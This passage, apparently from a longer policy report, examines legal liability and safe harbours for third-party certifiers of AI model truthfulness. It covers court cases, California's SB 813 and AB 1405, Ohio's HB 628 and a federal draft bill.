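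A false answer does not prove that a certificate was false. If a certificate allows errors on 2 percent of questions, a wrong dose given to a patient may be one of the permitted errors. To hold the certifier liable, the patient would have to show that the model's overall error rate was too high and that a careful certifier would have noticed. The developer may have replaced the model by the time of the trial, so a law that relied on lawsuits would need to make developers keep a working copy of every certified version and make certifiers keep their test records.

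A hospital that bought the system would have a better case than the patient, because it could show that it asked for the certificate, relied on it and lost money as a result. Lawsuits, like payment by insurers, would do little about falsehoods on history or politics, because the people misled usually have no claim.

Public authorities can sue even when nobody has a measurable loss. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, which companies paid to certify their websites' privacy practices, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000. Illinois's AI audit law also relies on public enforcement and gives private citizens no right to sue.

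Letting officials enforce liability brings back the danger of political pressure. S&P downgraded the US government's debt in 2011, and when the Justice Department later sued it, S&P claimed that the suit was retaliation. It withdrew the claim when it settled. A truthfulness certifier might also suspect retaliation, perhaps correctly, if the government sued it after it marked one of the president's favourite statistics as false.

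### Opinions about what is true

American speech law would treat a certificate's factual claims differently from its judgements. "This model gave false answers to 14 of 1,000 questions" is a statement of fact about a test, and a certifier that invented the number could hardly call it an opinion. "This model describes the evidence on minimum wages fairly" is a judgement, and courts would be reluctant to punish a certifier for it.

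In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that investors can sue even over an opinion in a company's share-offering documents if the speaker did not hold it, or if it was misleading because the speaker left out facts about its basis. On similar reasoning, a certifier might be liable for calling a client's answers defensible if it had never looked at the evidence. This would deal with some of the worst behaviour without asking a judge to settle an economic dispute.

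Being paid to endorse a product can also weaken the defence. In 1969 a California court ruled that a woman who had slipped in new shoes could sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had let the shoes carry its seal of approval. She could claim for negligent misrepresentation even though she had no contract with the magazine, but the court refused to make the publisher strictly liable.

Under the reasoning in the Abu Dhabi case, a certifier that sends its report only to a few buyers would have less constitutional protection than one that publishes it to everyone. Publication lets outsiders check the work, but it may make the certifier harder to sue. A legislature could reduce this conflict by requiring certifiers to promise, in their contracts with developers, to compensate buyers who rely on a careless certificate. Courts generally enforce such promises even when they concern speech.

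### Safe harbours and California's SB 813

Several American legislatures have considered protecting developers from liability if they pass an outside assessment. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, dated March 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private certifiers. If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged their property, the certificate would have been a complete defence against the resulting claims, except those of intentional misconduct.

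The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the bill, gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in its certified driving software, uses it anyway, and kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also warned that certifiers could compete for clients by lowering their standards.

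Such a safe harbour is an unusually valuable regulatory licence. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in claims and the safe harbour would block four-fifths of them. The certificate then saves it $40 million a year, or 160 times the $250,000 that grading might cost. A lenient certificate saves as much as a strict one and is easier to get. The safe harbour also weakens the developer's own incentive to keep its system accurate.

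Supporters of the bill argued that government agencies cannot keep up with AI, while independent experts can update their standards quickly, and that developers will not volunteer for demanding tests without some reward. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes that reward as a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supports the voluntary design but urges caution about who would do the certifying.

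Opponents included trial lawyers and technology companies' trade groups. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a developer can already tell a court that it followed a good standard, so a safe harbour matters mainly when the standard is poor. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

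The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, first weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. The bill stalled in May 2025, and the text revived in January 2026 had dropped the presumption too (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted law, under which an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The scheme is voluntary, and a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving certifiers. Developers may pay certifiers at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a general certificate of truthfulness might fall outside it.

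This rule is much better than a complete defence. A victim's lawyer can ask who did the audit and how carefully, so a certificate from a notoriously lax firm should carry little weight in court. Developers therefore have some reason to choose a certifier that a jury would respect. The effect depends on whether juries can tell careful certifiers from lax ones, and official approval may impress them more than it should.

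A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. Auditors who break its rules can lose their registration, and the state can refer them to the attorney general. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final version only bars them from seeking such a job during the audit.

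### Licensed verifiers in other states and in Congress

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would give certified developers far more protection than California does. It would create a presumption against liability if a licensed verifier had approved the system for the risk that caused the injury. To overcome that presumption, a victim would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

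| Measure | What a certificate does for a developer in court | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Replaced |
| California SB 813, May 2025 | Presumption of due care, which evidence can overcome | Dropped by January 2026 |
| California SB 813, as enacted | Counts as evidence | Signed in September 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Presumption against liability, which only clear and convincing evidence can overcome | Introduced; still in the House in January 2026 |

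The Ohio bill lists what the victim would have to prove, such as that the developer acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored its instructions. The list does not include carelessness by the verifier, so a developer that honestly described its system to a lax verifier would keep its protection even if the victim could prove that the verifier had hardly tested anything.

Under the bill, the attorney general must revoke a verifier's licence if a system it approved causes a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, unless the public interest justifies a chance to fix the problem. For a chatbot with millions of users, at least one such harm is almost certain, however good the verifier is. If the attorney general applied the rule literally, even good verifiers would soon lose their licences, but routinely granting second chances would remove the deterrent.

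Other states have been more cautious. Virginia ordered a study of licensed verifiers in April 2026, and Connecticut's legislature later passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot, Fathom reports. Minnesota's legislature has considered a bill to license verifiers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law in June 2026 that would require large developers to have a licensed verifier audit them twice a year. It would also shield the verifiers from liability, according to *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that in July the two representatives introduced a bill that is based on one part of the draft and also requires independent audits.

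By contrast, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, whose members might have to undergo audits, wanted auditors to face legal consequences for negligence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) quotes their letter. The groups were opposing AB 1405 at the time, and asking for strict conditions can be a way to delay a law. They may also have been more worried about auditors who leak secrets or wrongly fail a product than about auditors who are too lenient.

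The value of a legal shield for certifiers depends on whose lawsuits it blocks. Developers have the money and the motive to sue over a failing result, as the Colorado school district sued Moody's, and a small certifier might give in rather than pay for a trial. Brundage and colleagues propose narrow safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, designed to avoid leaving a liability gap. A law could protect certifiers from developers' suits over honest failing results while leaving them liable to buyers and victims for careless passes. That would push certifiers to be harsher, so a developer that thought it had failed unfairly should be able to demand a second test by a certifier it did not choose, with both results published.
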